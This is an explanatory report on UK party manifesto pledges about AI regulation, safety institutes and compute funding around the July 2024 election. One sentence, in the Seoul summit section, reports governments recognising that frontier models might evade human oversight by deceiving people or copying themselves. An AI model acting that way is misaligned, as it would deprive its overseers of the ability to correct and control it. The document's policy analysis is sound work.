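# What the parties promised on AI at the 2024 UK general election

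## British AI policy when the election was called

On 22 May 2024, Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, called a UK general election for 4 July, months before the law required one. His party lost office to Labour, led by Keir Starmer. The election was the first since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it came eight months after Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens, Reform UK and the Scottish National Party (SNP) each had to decide what, if anything, to promise about AI.

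When Sunak called the election, Britain had no general statute on AI. Existing regulators were applying five broad principles in their own fields. A new government institute tested advanced models with their developers' permission, and the developers had made safety promises that no court could enforce. The Conservative government had conceded in writing that these arrangements would probably not be enough in the long run, but it had set no date for a law.

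### What a manifesto commits a party to

A few weeks before polling day, British parties publish manifestos that set out what they would do in government. In 2024 the Liberal Democrats published theirs on 10 June, the Conservatives on 11 June, the Greens on 12 June, Labour on 13 June, Reform UK on 17 June and the SNP on 19 June. Manifesto pledges are not legally binding, but a government that drops or delays one may suffer politically when opponents and journalists quote it.

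Pledges carry more weight in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber. Under the Salisbury convention, the Lords does not block government bills promised in the governing party's manifesto, according to the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Does the Salisbury convention apply in a minority government?* adds that the Lords gives such a bill a second reading (the debate on its principle), does not pass "wrecking amendments", and lets it through in reasonable time. Full Fact's *The Energy Bill and the Salisbury Convention* defines a wrecking amendment as one that changes what the government's manifesto intended. Peers can still revise the detail and ask the Commons to think again. They follow the convention by choice, because it is not a law.

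The convention protects a bill only once a government has introduced it, and nobody can use it to force a government to introduce one. Its protection also depends on the pledge's wording, so a party that promises rules for a few AI companies can claim protection for a bill that does that, but arguably not for a much wider AI law.

### Rules for developers and rules on use

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, while a narrow one might only predict the shapes of proteins. For its 2023 summit, the government defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever a company releases a more capable one.

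A state can regulate AI at two points, development and use. Developer-level rules place duties on the company that builds a model, such as testing it for dangerous capabilities before release. Rules on use apply to the banks, hospitals, employers and others that use the model in a particular setting.

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which the UK government published in February 2024 after a public consultation, uses an invented case to show who can be held liable when an AI system causes harm. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The company built it on a foundation model (a model trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks) from a developer abroad, which had trained the model on biased employment records. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, who brings a discrimination claim. The law commonly holds the last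 business in the chain liable, here the accountancy firm, and in limited circumstances the software company. The developer is the hardest of the three to hold liable, even though its training data caused the problem.

### The white paper of March 2023

British policy began with rules on use. A white paper is a document in which a government sets out its plans, often before legislating, and the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which shares its title with the later response, went before Parliament on 29 March 2023. In it ministers chose what people came to call the sectoral approach. There would be no single AI law and no new AI regulator. Existing bodies, such as the Financial Conduct Authority in finance and Ofcom in communications, would each apply five shared principles in their own field:

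- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and obtain a remedy

A central team in government would watch for risks that fell between regulators' remits and help the regulators coordinate. The government reasoned that the danger of most AI systems depends on where and how people use them, so a blanket rule would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

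No Act of Parliament obliged regulators to follow the principles. Ministers at first expected to legislate to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to them. In August 2023 a cross-party committee of MPs urged ministers to include a tightly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech, in which a government lists the laws it plans to propose. The MPs warned that the months before the election were the last chance to pass anything until late 2025. Ministers answered that they did not want to rush. In December Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the same committee that no AI bill would come before the election, although every government would "have to legislate eventually".

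### Bletchley, the AI Safety Institute and Seoul

Sunak relied on diplomacy and testing for the most powerful models. The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI and the need to work together on them. At the government's request, seven leading developers had published their safety policies shortly before the summit. A group of companies also agreed to let governments test new models before release.

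Sources differ on how many companies agreed to this. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) gives nine, while Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) mentions four major developers.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, was to do the testing for Britain. It grew out of a taskforce set up earlier in 2023, and Sunak announced it as a permanent organisation just before the summit. Its staff evaluate advanced models, carry out safety research and exchange information with other governments and with companies. The UK government said that AISI "is not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe and could not compel a company to hand over a model. If it found a dangerous capability, it would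 raise it with the developer and the rest of government.

That weakness showed within six months, when Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access to a model before release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so, according to the report. When MPs asked Donelan which models the institute would test in advance, she did not confirm any. Politico was the only source for the report, and the MPs who later cited it added the words "if true". AISI published evaluations of five models in May, but all five were already available to the public.

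Britain and South Korea jointly hosted a second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the government, sixteen companies promised to identify and manage severe risks from their models, to be accountable for doing so, and to be suitably open with outsiders, including governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, particularly welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the governments present recognised that frontier models might become able "to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves.

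These were voluntary commitments, with no legal penalty for a company that broke them. Sunak called the election on the summit's second day.

### The case for binding rules, and the decision to wait

The February 2024 response is the Conservative government's fullest statement of its views on frontier AI before the campaign. Ministers used most of it to defend the sectoral approach. They also announced £10 million to build regulators' expertise in AI and asked a number of regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. In one part, however, they made what they called a "pro-innovation case" for "targeted binding requirements" on the small number of organisations developing highly capable general-purpose AI, a term that covers much the same models as "frontier AI".

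The UK government's argument began with the limits of regulating how AI is used. One flaw in a general-purpose model can cause harm in recruitment, healthcare and other sectors at once, and no single regulator's remit covers such a model. Many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train these systems, and the businesses that deploy them may be badly placed to find or fix a fault in a model they did not build. The government concluded that the developers with the least clear legal responsibilities were making systems with some of the greatest potential risks.

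Ministers thought voluntary commitments by AI companies helped but doubted that they would last. Companies were competing hard to release more capable models, and their commercial incentives might not always match the public good. The commitments would also become harder to police if more firms developed the most advanced models. The government therefore expected that all countries would "in time" want mandatory measures on how companies design, develop and deploy such systems.

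The document partly described what those measures might look like. They would apply only to models above a threshold of capability, which ministers suggested estimating from the computing power used to train a model and its results in tests of risky capabilities. The threshold would have to change over time because the technology develops quickly. Developers could be required to disclose information about training data, manage risks, meet standards of corporate governance, and act against misuse or unfair bias. Ministers left some of the hardest questions open, including when it might be necessary to pause a model's development and whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on releasing a model openly.

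They then declined to legislate. Acting too early, they argued, could miss the real risks, date quickly or stifle innovation. Before bringing in a law the government would want to be satisfied that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and it had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
- it could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively
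- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- a law would reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition

These conditions were demanding, and ministers would have judged for themselves when the conditions had been met. They set no date or measurable trigger. Some of the evidence they needed was also hard to get. The government expected AISI's testing to inform its decisions on regulation, but AISI had access to unreleased models only if companies chose to provide it. Politico's report in April was directly relevant to the second condition because it suggested that some companies were not keeping to what they had agreed at Bletchley.

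The Financial Times reported in April 2024 that officials were starting to draft legislation that would probably limit the production of large language models, the type of model behind ChatGPT. But on 10 May Viscount Camrose, the junior minister for AI, told the Lords that the government's non-statutory approach was "still the right one for now", though it was not ruling out new law. The Conservative manifesto a month later left out the February proposal.

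### What the election cut short

Camrose was speaking in a debate on the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] (2023), which his government did not support. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning one brought forward by an individual parliamentarian rather than the government. Its central proposal was an AI Authority. Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords* says the authority would keep regulators in different sectors aligned and ensure that gaps between them were covered. The bill would have given a statutory basis to the coordination that the white paper had left to a team inside a ministry.

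The bill passed easily through the Lords. Peers debated its principle on 22 March 2024, proposed no amendments at committee stage, and sent it to the Commons on 10 May. In the last debate, recorded in Hansard's *Third Reading* (2024), Holmes called it "strange" that a summit as successful as Bletchley had produced only a voluntary code. Lord Leong, for Labour, said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". A month later, his party's manifesto promised it for the companies building the most powerful models. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, complained that Britain was losing the lead Sunak had given it, but Camrose did not accept that.

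The bill died when Parliament dissolved on 30 May, but it was unlikely to become law anyway. Private members' bills seldom do, as *UK AI Regulation Bill scrapped for now* (2024), a note by the law firm Fieldfisher, points out, and this one still had to pass the Commons, where the government opposed it and had a majority.

The dissolution of Parliament also ended the Commons committee that had pressed for a bill in 2023. The committee had been investigating AI since October 2022 and had heard 33 witnesses. On 23 May, the day after Sunak's announcement, five of its eleven members, all Conservatives, met and agreed its 211-paragraph final report. Some of the footnotes cite web pages that staff had consulted that day. The report came out on 28 May, two days before the dissolution. This suggests a hurried finish, although the MPs had clearly written with an election in mind, since they addressed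 their conclusions to whoever won.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took a more cautious position than Holmes's bill. It accepted the sectoral approach and asked the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if regulators' powers and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It also criticised the February conditions for legislating as vague. The committee wanted ministers to specify what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a level of compute or model performance, and report to Parliament every quarter on whether AI had reached it. It judged the £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient". Divided equally among the 14 regulators that had to publish plans, the money would give each the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's yearly UK turnover.

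The committee agreed with the government that existential risk from AI, the possibility of a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, was high impact but low probability. It wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms and the national security services, with AISI's help, to keep watch on the rest. It was firmer about access to models. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the press notice for the report, Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, called for the next government to name publicly any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release. The official reply to the committee's recommendations came from a Labour government on 10 January 2025.

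## Labour: binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models

Labour's manifesto, *Change* (2024), is more than 130 pages long and discusses frontier AI companies in one sentence. In that sentence, on page 35, Labour promised to make AI safe through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", along with a ban on making sexually explicit deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

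Binding regulation means duties that Parliament sets in law and that a regulator or court can enforce. Labour promised it only for developers. Its deepfake ban would apply to anyone who makes such an image, but it covers only that one use of AI. Labour promised no general AI law for the employers, banks and hospitals that buy AI tools, and left the Conservatives' sectoral approach to them largely unchanged.

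The promise on frontier AI comes in the chapter on economic growth, at the end of a paragraph about regulators. Labour complained that regulators were "ill-equipped" for new technologies that cut across industries. Its main remedy was a Regulatory Innovation Office, which would bring together existing functions in government, help regulators update their rules, speed up approvals and coordinate on issues that cross regulators' boundaries. The chapters on national security and foreign policy mention cyber-attacks, misinformation and "rapid technological change", but not AI.

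Labour had an economic argument for regulating AI. A year before the manifesto, the Labour Party's *National Policy Forum Final Policy Documents* said that setting standards quickly would attract investment from firms "looking for guardrails and certainty". On that view, rules for AI developers and support for the AI industry complement each other. The manifesto's placement of AI regulation under growth is only weak evidence of this thinking, because Labour put nearly all its technology policy there.

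### How many companies make a "handful"?

Labour did not define "handful" or "most powerful", and a bill would have to. The Conservatives had suggested two measures in February 2024, compute and test results. Compute is simpler to work through because it is a single number.

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters in a model (the internal values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens it learns from (fragments of text, often shorter than a word), and then by about six. Nineteen days after the election, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. By this method, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

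The European Union and the United States had already set different thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American companies to report on models above 10^26, ten times the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two, so the choice between them would have determined whether a British law covered Meta.

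In the summer of 2024, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered roughly half a dozen companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had passed it or were about to. The chipmaker Nvidia had just released a model slightly above it, and one or two smaller developers were close. Several of these companies do not publish their figures, so the count relies partly on outside estimates. Half a dozen is a handful, but the number soon grew. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how companies train AI models, had counted over 30 models at the scale of GPT-4, or above about 10^25 operations. Big developers release several models each. At three per company, 30 models would mean ten companies. The 2025 count is also a minimum for today, because a model that has passed the threshold stays above it.

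A law with a threshold of 10^26 would instead have applied to nobody at first, because no company had announced a model of that size when Britain voted. By mid-2025, outside estimates put Elon Musk's company xAI above the threshold, possibly along with one or two others.

The list of companies that signed the Seoul commitments is the other obvious candidate, since Labour often described its plan as turning voluntary promises into law. Sixteen companies signed at the summit, which is a large number to call a handful. They included the leading American developers, but also IBM, Samsung and the South Korean internet company Naver, which few people would have named among the builders of the most powerful models. A law that applied only to signatories would also give companies a reason not to sign.

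All three tests would have missed DeepSeek. The Chinese company did not sign at Seoul, and by the same formula its V3 model of December 2024 took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the lower threshold, but its performance was close to that of leading American models. Only a threshold based at least partly on capability would have included it.

A fixed compute threshold would draw in more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. Parliament could instead define the group relative to the leading models of the day, which would keep it small, but a company near the edge could not be sure from year to year whether the law applied to it. The word "handful" suggests that Labour had a relative definition in mind. The wording could also matter in the House of Lords, where peers might reasonably ask whether a bill covering ten or sixteen companies was the one in the manifesto.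 Even the widest of these readings is much narrower than European law. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* calls the scope of the EU's AI Act "far broader".

Labour also did not say where the law would apply. Of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain. If the rules covered only models trained in the UK, they would miss most of the companies Labour wanted to regulate. If they covered any model offered to British customers, ministers would have to enforce them against foreign companies, which could then keep their newest models out of the country.

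### What developers would have to do

Calling a rule "binding" means it has legal force but doesn't specify what companies must do. To learn what Labour's rules would require, voters had to look back at what its politicians had said since 2023, and their position had changed a good deal in that time.

In 2023 Labour wanted to license AI much as the state licenses nuclear power and medicines, according to *Nick Forbes explores the future of AI under the next Labour government*, a note on an event hosted by a former member of Starmer's shadow cabinet. Licensing is a strong form of control because a company must get permission before it goes ahead. The manifesto does not mention licensing AI.

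The party's formal policy programme was far more tentative. Labour draws up this programme through its National Policy Forum, which brings together local parties, trade unions and elected representatives. The forum agreed the final text in Nottingham in July 2023, after more than three years of work. According to LabourList (2023), a news site that covers the party, the text ran to 116 pages and went to delegates for approval at the October conference. In it Labour promised a "principles-based approach" to AI, built on fairness, accountability and safety by design, which was close to what the Conservatives were already doing. Labour said only that it would "explore whether" the companies behind foundation models should also face regulation. It also wanted Britain to be an international convenor on AI safety, a role Sunak took on at Bletchley a few weeks after the conference.

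On 2 November 2023, the second day of Sunak's summit, Peter Kyle, the shadow science and technology secretary, said that Labour in office would "urgently introduce binding regulation of the small group of companies" whose models were the most powerful. The Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* reports his warning that, unchecked, such models could spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons. Labour's manifesto seven months later used very nearly the same wording, but dropped "urgently" and the reference to terrorists.

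Kyle also said what the companies would have to do:

- report to the government before training a model above a certain level of capability
- carry out safety tests under independent oversight
- keep their information secure, presumably so that nobody could steal a dangerous model

The first of these duties, reporting before training, is harder to write into law than it sounds, because nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. A developer can only predict them, mostly from the compute it plans to use, so the duty would probably have to rely on a compute threshold after all.

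In a BBC interview in February 2024, Kyle said Labour would also require companies to release all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code," he said, as quoted by Verdict. The voluntary arrangement he wanted to replace came from Bletchley, and a government statement to the UK Parliament described it as a joint agreement to test frontier models before and after their release. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* said Labour's proposals went "significantly further", since companies had agreed only to cooperate on testing and Labour would oblige them to hand over the results.

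On 12 June, the day before the manifesto came out, Kyle repeated the promise to technology executives and investors at London Tech Week. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) reports that he said Labour would "require the frontier AI labs to release their safety data". He also said that Labour did not want to disrupt the voluntary code, and would "legislate the standards that are already in the voluntary code" so that new entrants to the market had to meet them too.

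Together, these statements describe a workable scheme in which a company planning a very capable model would tell officials in advance, test the model with outsiders watching, protect it from theft and give the government the results. The scheme would have dealt with the gap in AISI's access to unreleased models that Politico reported in April 2024.

It is unclear, though, what would happen if the results were alarming. None of the duties Kyle listed would let the government stop a release or order a company to fix its model. At Seoul, companies had promised to halt models that posed extreme risks until they could make them safe. A law covering only reporting and data sharing would require less of companies than they had already promised. It would require much more if "the standards that are already in the voluntary code" included the Seoul commitments. Kyle had begun talking about a code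 before the Seoul summit, and in the reported part of his June speech he did not say which promises he meant.

The day after the election, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, said it expected a formal version of the Seoul commitments. Companies would have to test for dangerous capabilities and to write and follow "responsible scaling policies", their own rules on what extra safeguards to adopt as their models become more capable. The newsletter called this outcome "aspirational" and was sure that companies would lobby hard to weaken any law.

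The word "release" is also ambiguous. In February Kyle talked about giving test data to the government, but in June he spoke of releasing safety data without saying to whom. If the data were published, independent researchers could check a company's claims, but rivals could also learn how a model works and criminals could learn what it can do. Requiring companies to inform only officials would avoid those risks, but the public would have to rely on the government's word.

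### Who would enforce the rules, and when

Labour's manifesto named no regulator to enforce the rules and set no penalties for breaking them. The Regulatory Innovation Office was unlikely to enforce them, since its job was to help other regulators work faster.

AISI was the more natural choice. At London Tech Week Kyle promised to keep the institute and "put it on a statutory footing", which means having an Act of Parliament establish it and give it powers. AISI existed by ministerial decision, so another minister could close it or change its purpose without asking Parliament. An Act could protect it from that. An Act could also give the institute the right to demand access to models, or it could simply write AISI's existing research role into law and leave companies free to refuse. Kyle did not say whether AISI would enforce the new duties or only receive the data.

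This promise was not in the manifesto. The chapter on growth used the phrase "on a statutory footing", but only about a new Industrial Strategy Council. A government could still argue that a law for AISI was part of introducing "binding regulation", and peers might well accept that under the Salisbury convention. However, the argument would rest on an inference from the manifesto and a speech that Kyle gave the day before.

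The manifesto set aside no money for enforcement either. Labour listed the cost of its new policies in a fiscal plan at the back and explained that any policy not listed would be funded from existing budgets or cost nothing. AI regulation was not listed, but it is hard to see how it could have cost nothing, because checking a frontier developer's safety tests takes specialists whom those developers are keen to hire. Kyle's department would presumably have had to pay for it by cutting other spending.

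The manifesto also gave no date for the binding rules, though it set deadlines for other promises, including employment legislation within 100 days and a defence review within a year. Kyle had used the word "urgently" in November 2023 and Lord Leong repeated it in the Lords in May 2024, but the manifesto omitted it a month later. Transformer noted that Politico had reported both that an AI bill was unlikely to feature in Labour's first King's Speech and that civil servants had already begun drafting one.

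The newsletter also reported that Kirsty Innes of Labour Together, a think tank close to Starmer, was "effectively writing the party's AI policy", and that Faculty AI, a British AI company, had lent Kyle's office a member of staff to work on the subject. Opposition parties have few researchers of their own and often borrow them, but this loan meant that someone from the AI industry was helping to prepare AI policy.

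### How much of this was new?

News reports on the day of the launch presented the pledge as a break with Conservative policy. LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024), a Press Association story, contrasted it with the government's decision to rely on existing regulators. That was a fair account of the policy in force, but it left out how far the Conservatives had already moved towards binding rules in principle. Sunak had accepted at Bletchley that "binding" rules would probably be necessary one day, and three months later his ministers made the case for "targeted binding requirements".

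Labour's "handful of companies" is almost the same group of developers that Conservative ministers had in mind. Neither party proposed a general AI law, and both would have left most uses of AI to existing regulators. The Conservative document was in some ways more developed. Ministers had discussed thresholds, possible duties and pauses in development. Labour's manifesto has none of this, and Kyle's statements cover only part of it.

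Labour added a decision to legislate. It dropped the Conservatives' four conditions for a law without claiming that they had been met. In June, Kyle argued for legislation so that the standards would last and would apply to firms that had never signed up to them. His case hardly depended on companies misbehaving. Conservative ministers had shared his concern about the standards in February but concluded that a law could wait. Kyle thought that it should be in place before new firms arrived.

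This difference is real, but smaller than Kyle's attacks on Sunak suggested. In LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), Kyle calls Sunak an "inaction man" whom the United States and the EU had left behind. Seven months later, his own party promised to act without saying when. If the Conservatives had legislated "in time" and Labour at some point in a five-year parliament, they might have produced much the same Act a few years apart. But Labour had made a public promise that voters, journalists and peers could hold it to, while the Conservatives had left their version out of their manifesto.

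The duty to hand over test data was Labour's most distinctive proposal, though the manifesto did not state it explicitly. In its February response, the government had mentioned disclosure, but mainly of information about training data, and had assumed that AISI would keep testing models by agreement. Kyle wanted a legal right to the test results. Since the government expected to use AISI's findings to decide whether more regulation was necessary, this may have been the most useful power to take first.

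### AI in Labour's plans for growth, health and work

Most of Labour's other promises on AI were meant to expand its development and use. The party said its industrial strategy would support the AI sector and remove planning barriers to new data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. It would also change national planning policy to make digital infrastructure easier to build. Labour complained throughout the chapter that the planning system held back growth, and its examples included laboratories, railways and battery factories as well as data centres.

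Kyle was blunter at London Tech Week. He told his audience that government added delays when it could have been a partner to companies that wanted to build, and he asked why it was "the most significant barrier" instead. Some of the technology companies that his regulation would cover were also among the most likely investors in British data centres. A minister who wants a company to spend billions in Britain has a reason to regulate it lightly, and Labour did not explain how it would weigh investment against regulation.

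Kyle also cited a scenario from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster, in which businesses adopted AI widely. Davies's report of the speech puts the gain in productivity at 0.5%, or £75 billion by the fifth year. Those numbers roughly fit together if productivity rises by an extra 0.5% every year for five years. A single rise of 0.5% would be worth under £14 billion, because Britain's economy produces something like £2.7 trillion a year. Kyle said it was "staggering" that the government had seen this potential and "left it on the table". The scenario, though, assumes the widespread adoption that Labour was hoping to bring about.

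The National Data Library was the least familiar of these promises. Labour said it would bring together existing research programmes and help deliver "data-driven public services", with strong safeguards and benefits for the whole public. It did not explain whose data the library would hold or who could use it, and Davies noted that Kyle gave no cost. The 2023 policy programme gives some idea of Labour's reasoning. In it, Labour argued that publicly held data had great value for public and private innovation, and pointed to UK Biobank, a large store of health information that volunteers have provided for research. Labour also wanted society to be "fairly rewarded" for the data it generates, which suggests charging companies for access, but the manifesto did not include this.

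Labour was more specific about AI in its chapter on the NHS, where it promised to use the technology to make diagnosis faster and more accurate, "saving potentially thousands of lives". A new fund would double the number of CT and MRI scanners, and Labour argued that modern scanners with "embedded AI" find smaller tumours and work more quickly. The fiscal plan allots £250 million to the scanners in 2028–29, about 5% of the £4.8 billion set aside for Labour's new public-service policies that year. No other promise connected with AI has its own line in the plan, and most of the money would presumably go on the machines themselves, with AI as one of their features.

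Labour's promises to workers on AI are less clear. The manifesto promised to implement the party's "New Deal for Working People", a separate plan for employment rights, "in full". Its summary of the plan covers zero-hours contracts, the practice of firing staff and rehiring them on worse terms, and rights from the first day in a job, but does not mention AI. The 2023 policy programme was more direct. It promised workers "new rights, protections and access to training" to keep pace with technological change, and Labour wanted people's privacy protected both in and outside the workplace. For someone whose employer uses software to sift job applications or monitor staff, such rules would matter more from day to day than any duty on OpenAI or Google, but the manifesto gave no indication that Labour had considered them.

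## The Conservatives: computing power, public services and a record on safety

The Conservatives published their manifesto on 11 June 2024, two days before Labour. It ran to more than 70 pages and mentioned AI in seven sentences, none of them about regulation. They promised to spend money on computing power and to use more AI in public services. They did not defend the regulatory system they had built in government or announce the next step that ministers had outlined in February.

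The Conservatives' main statement on AI is in a passage on innovation in the economy chapter of *Clear Plan. Bold Action. Secure Future* (2024). They predicted that AI would "accelerate human progress in the 21st century", as the steam engine and electricity had in the 19th. They added that Britain was well placed to lead this change and "is already leading global work on AI safety".

In their manifesto, the Conservatives compared AI to steam and electricity only to make a point about growth. Those technologies spread through almost every industry, and in February ministers had treated the same breadth in general-purpose AI as a problem for regulators. The manifesto's claim about safety describes work already under way and includes no promise.

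### AI in public services

The Conservatives promised to double "digital and AI expertise in the civil service". The pledge appears in a list of efficiency measures that begins with cutting the civil service to its pre-pandemic size, so departments would have had to recruit scarce specialists while reducing other staff. The party did not give a starting figure or a date. Because the pledge combined digital and AI skills, a government could have met it largely by hiring ordinary software engineers.

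The party was more specific about the NHS, promising to invest £3.4 billion in technology. It expected NHS productivity to grow by 1.9% a year from 2025–26, saving a total of £35 billion by the end of the decade. The NHS would use AI to give doctors and nurses more time with patients, presumably by taking over some of their paperwork. The party also promised technology, probably AI although it did not say so, to help clinicians read MRI and CT scans faster, which would speed up results for 130,000 patients a year.

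The Conservative Party promised a new "medtech pathway" to bring cost-effective medical technology, including AI, into use quickly across the NHS. In the same chapter it promised the life sciences "nimble and agile regulation" and a well-equipped MHRA, the agency that regulates medicines and medical devices. This applied the sectoral approach, though the party did not present it that way.

The party promised the police "technology like facial recognition". It set no limits on how officers could use it, although this is one of the most disputed uses of AI.

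The Conservatives supported laws on two uses of AI, but their manifesto contained no rules for developers. They promised to create an offence of making sexualised deepfake images, as Labour did, and they expected automated vehicles on British roads within five years under legislation the government had just passed.

The manifesto had one sentence on writers, musicians and artists, which promised to ensure that creators were "properly protected and remunerated for their work" while making the most of AI. Behind this was a dispute over AI companies training their models on copyrighted work. According to the law firm CMS's *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024), the government had asked the Intellectual Property Office in 2023 to produce a voluntary code, and conceded in February 2024 that rights holders and developers would not agree on one. Ministers said they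 would set out further proposals "soon", but had not done so when Sunak called the election, and the manifesto contains none.

In April, officials in two departments had proposed letting rights holders opt out of having their work used, according to *UK starts drafting AI regulations for most powerful models* (2024), a Bloomberg report in The Star. An opt-out would let artists refuse, but it would not by itself get them paid. In May, the Commons science committee had recommended licences, under which AI companies would pay for the work they used. The word "remunerated" fits licences better, but the Conservatives did not choose between the two.

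### Mostly existing plans

Most of this was already government policy. Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) found "little by way of new commitments" on technology, and noted that ministers had previously promised the extra expertise in the civil service and the NHS investment. Of the AI promises, only the medtech pathway and the deepfake offence would clearly have created something that did not yet exist.

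Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, called the manifesto "an opportunity missed" in ITPro's *Conservative Party outlines tech sector plans in new manifesto* (2024). She complained that it left out most of "a year-plus of hard work in AI", including what she saw as a commitment to "elegant" regulation. She objected mainly to the manifesto's vagueness, and wanted the party to set out principles for a digital future and explain how it would deliver them. ITPro does not report her asking for binding rules on developers.

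Computer Weekly said AI featured "heavily" in the Conservative manifesto, while ITPro said the word appeared infrequently. ITPro's description was more accurate, as the whole document contained seven sentences on AI.

### The £1.5 billion for computing power

The Conservatives' largest funding pledge for AI was for computing power. They promised to "continue investing over £1.5 billion in large-scale compute clusters", which are groups of processors working together. The clusters were meant to help Britain exploit AI and support research into its "safe and responsible use".

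Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, had announced the money in two main stages. In the Budget of 15 March 2023 he promised around £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and an AI Research Resource, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science* (2023). An exascale machine can perform a billion billion calculations a second, as UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* explains. The government later chose the University of Edinburgh as the preferred site for the supercomputer. The research resource funds computing power for AI research.

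The second stage came in that November's Autumn Statement, when Hunt added £500 million over two years to expand the research resource. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor's 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023) said start-ups and other small businesses would also be able to use it. Times Higher Education's *Autumn statement* quoted the Treasury as saying that "total planned investment in compute" now came to more than £1.5 billion.

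The two announcements add up to only £1.4 billion. UKTN's *General election* (2024) reaches £1.5 billion by putting the Budget money at £1 billion. Figures from August 2024 suggest a total of £1.6 billion. By then the plans consisted of £800 million for the supercomputer, £300 million already committed to the research resource and another £500 million to expand it. If the supercomputer always accounted for £800 million, the original Budget left only about £100 million for the research resource, and ministers must have later raised that to £300 million.

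About half the total was therefore for the Edinburgh machine, which the university expected researchers to use for drug discovery, climate science, astrophysics and engineering as well as AI. The manifesto presented the whole sum as an investment in AI.

When Hunt first announced the money, the technology trade body techUK said in *Spring Budget 2023* (2023) that it "strongly welcomes" the funding. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy responds to Spring Budget 2023* (2023) called the supercomputer and the research resource "welcome initiatives" for the AI sector.

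A month after the election, the new Labour government shelved the £800 million for the supercomputer and the £500 million for the research resource, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. Together these made up about four-fifths of what the Conservatives had promised to "continue investing". The technology department said the Conservatives had never allocated this money in the department's budget. The other £300 million survived because it was already in place, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

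Andrew Griffith, the shadow science secretary, replied that officials had told ministers before the election that the department would probably underspend that year. That did not answer the point, because one year's underspend could hardly have paid for an £800 million machine, and Griffith did not claim that it would.

Peter Kyle, by then the science secretary, went further before a Lords committee in November. "I did not cut anything," he said, because the programme "did not exist in the first place". According to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), he said that nobody could show him any departmental document confirming the funding. Kyle had an obvious interest in blaming his predecessors, but the Conservatives' own statements lend his account some support. A week after the 2023 Budget, the minister George Freeman told Parliament that the £900 million was "subject to business case approval",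 as Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023) records.

Government departments receive their budgets through spending reviews, and the one then in force ended in March 2025. Much of the supercomputer's cost would probably have fallen after that date, in years with no budget yet set. A chancellor can sincerely announce a project funded this way, but his successor can drop it without cutting any existing budget. The Conservatives had told voters that the measures in their manifesto were "fully funded". Edinburgh had meanwhile spent £31 million on a building for the machine.

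Labour's decision drew more criticism than the pledge had. The businessman Chris van der Kuyl called it "idiotic", and Sue Daley of techUK said that Britain would lose out to other countries unless ministers quickly made new proposals. Coveney and Highfield (2024) argued in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* for a long-term plan that would survive changes of political mood. Kyle told the Lords committee that his department's future plans for digital infrastructure would be "fully funded and fully costed".

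### The missing policy on regulation

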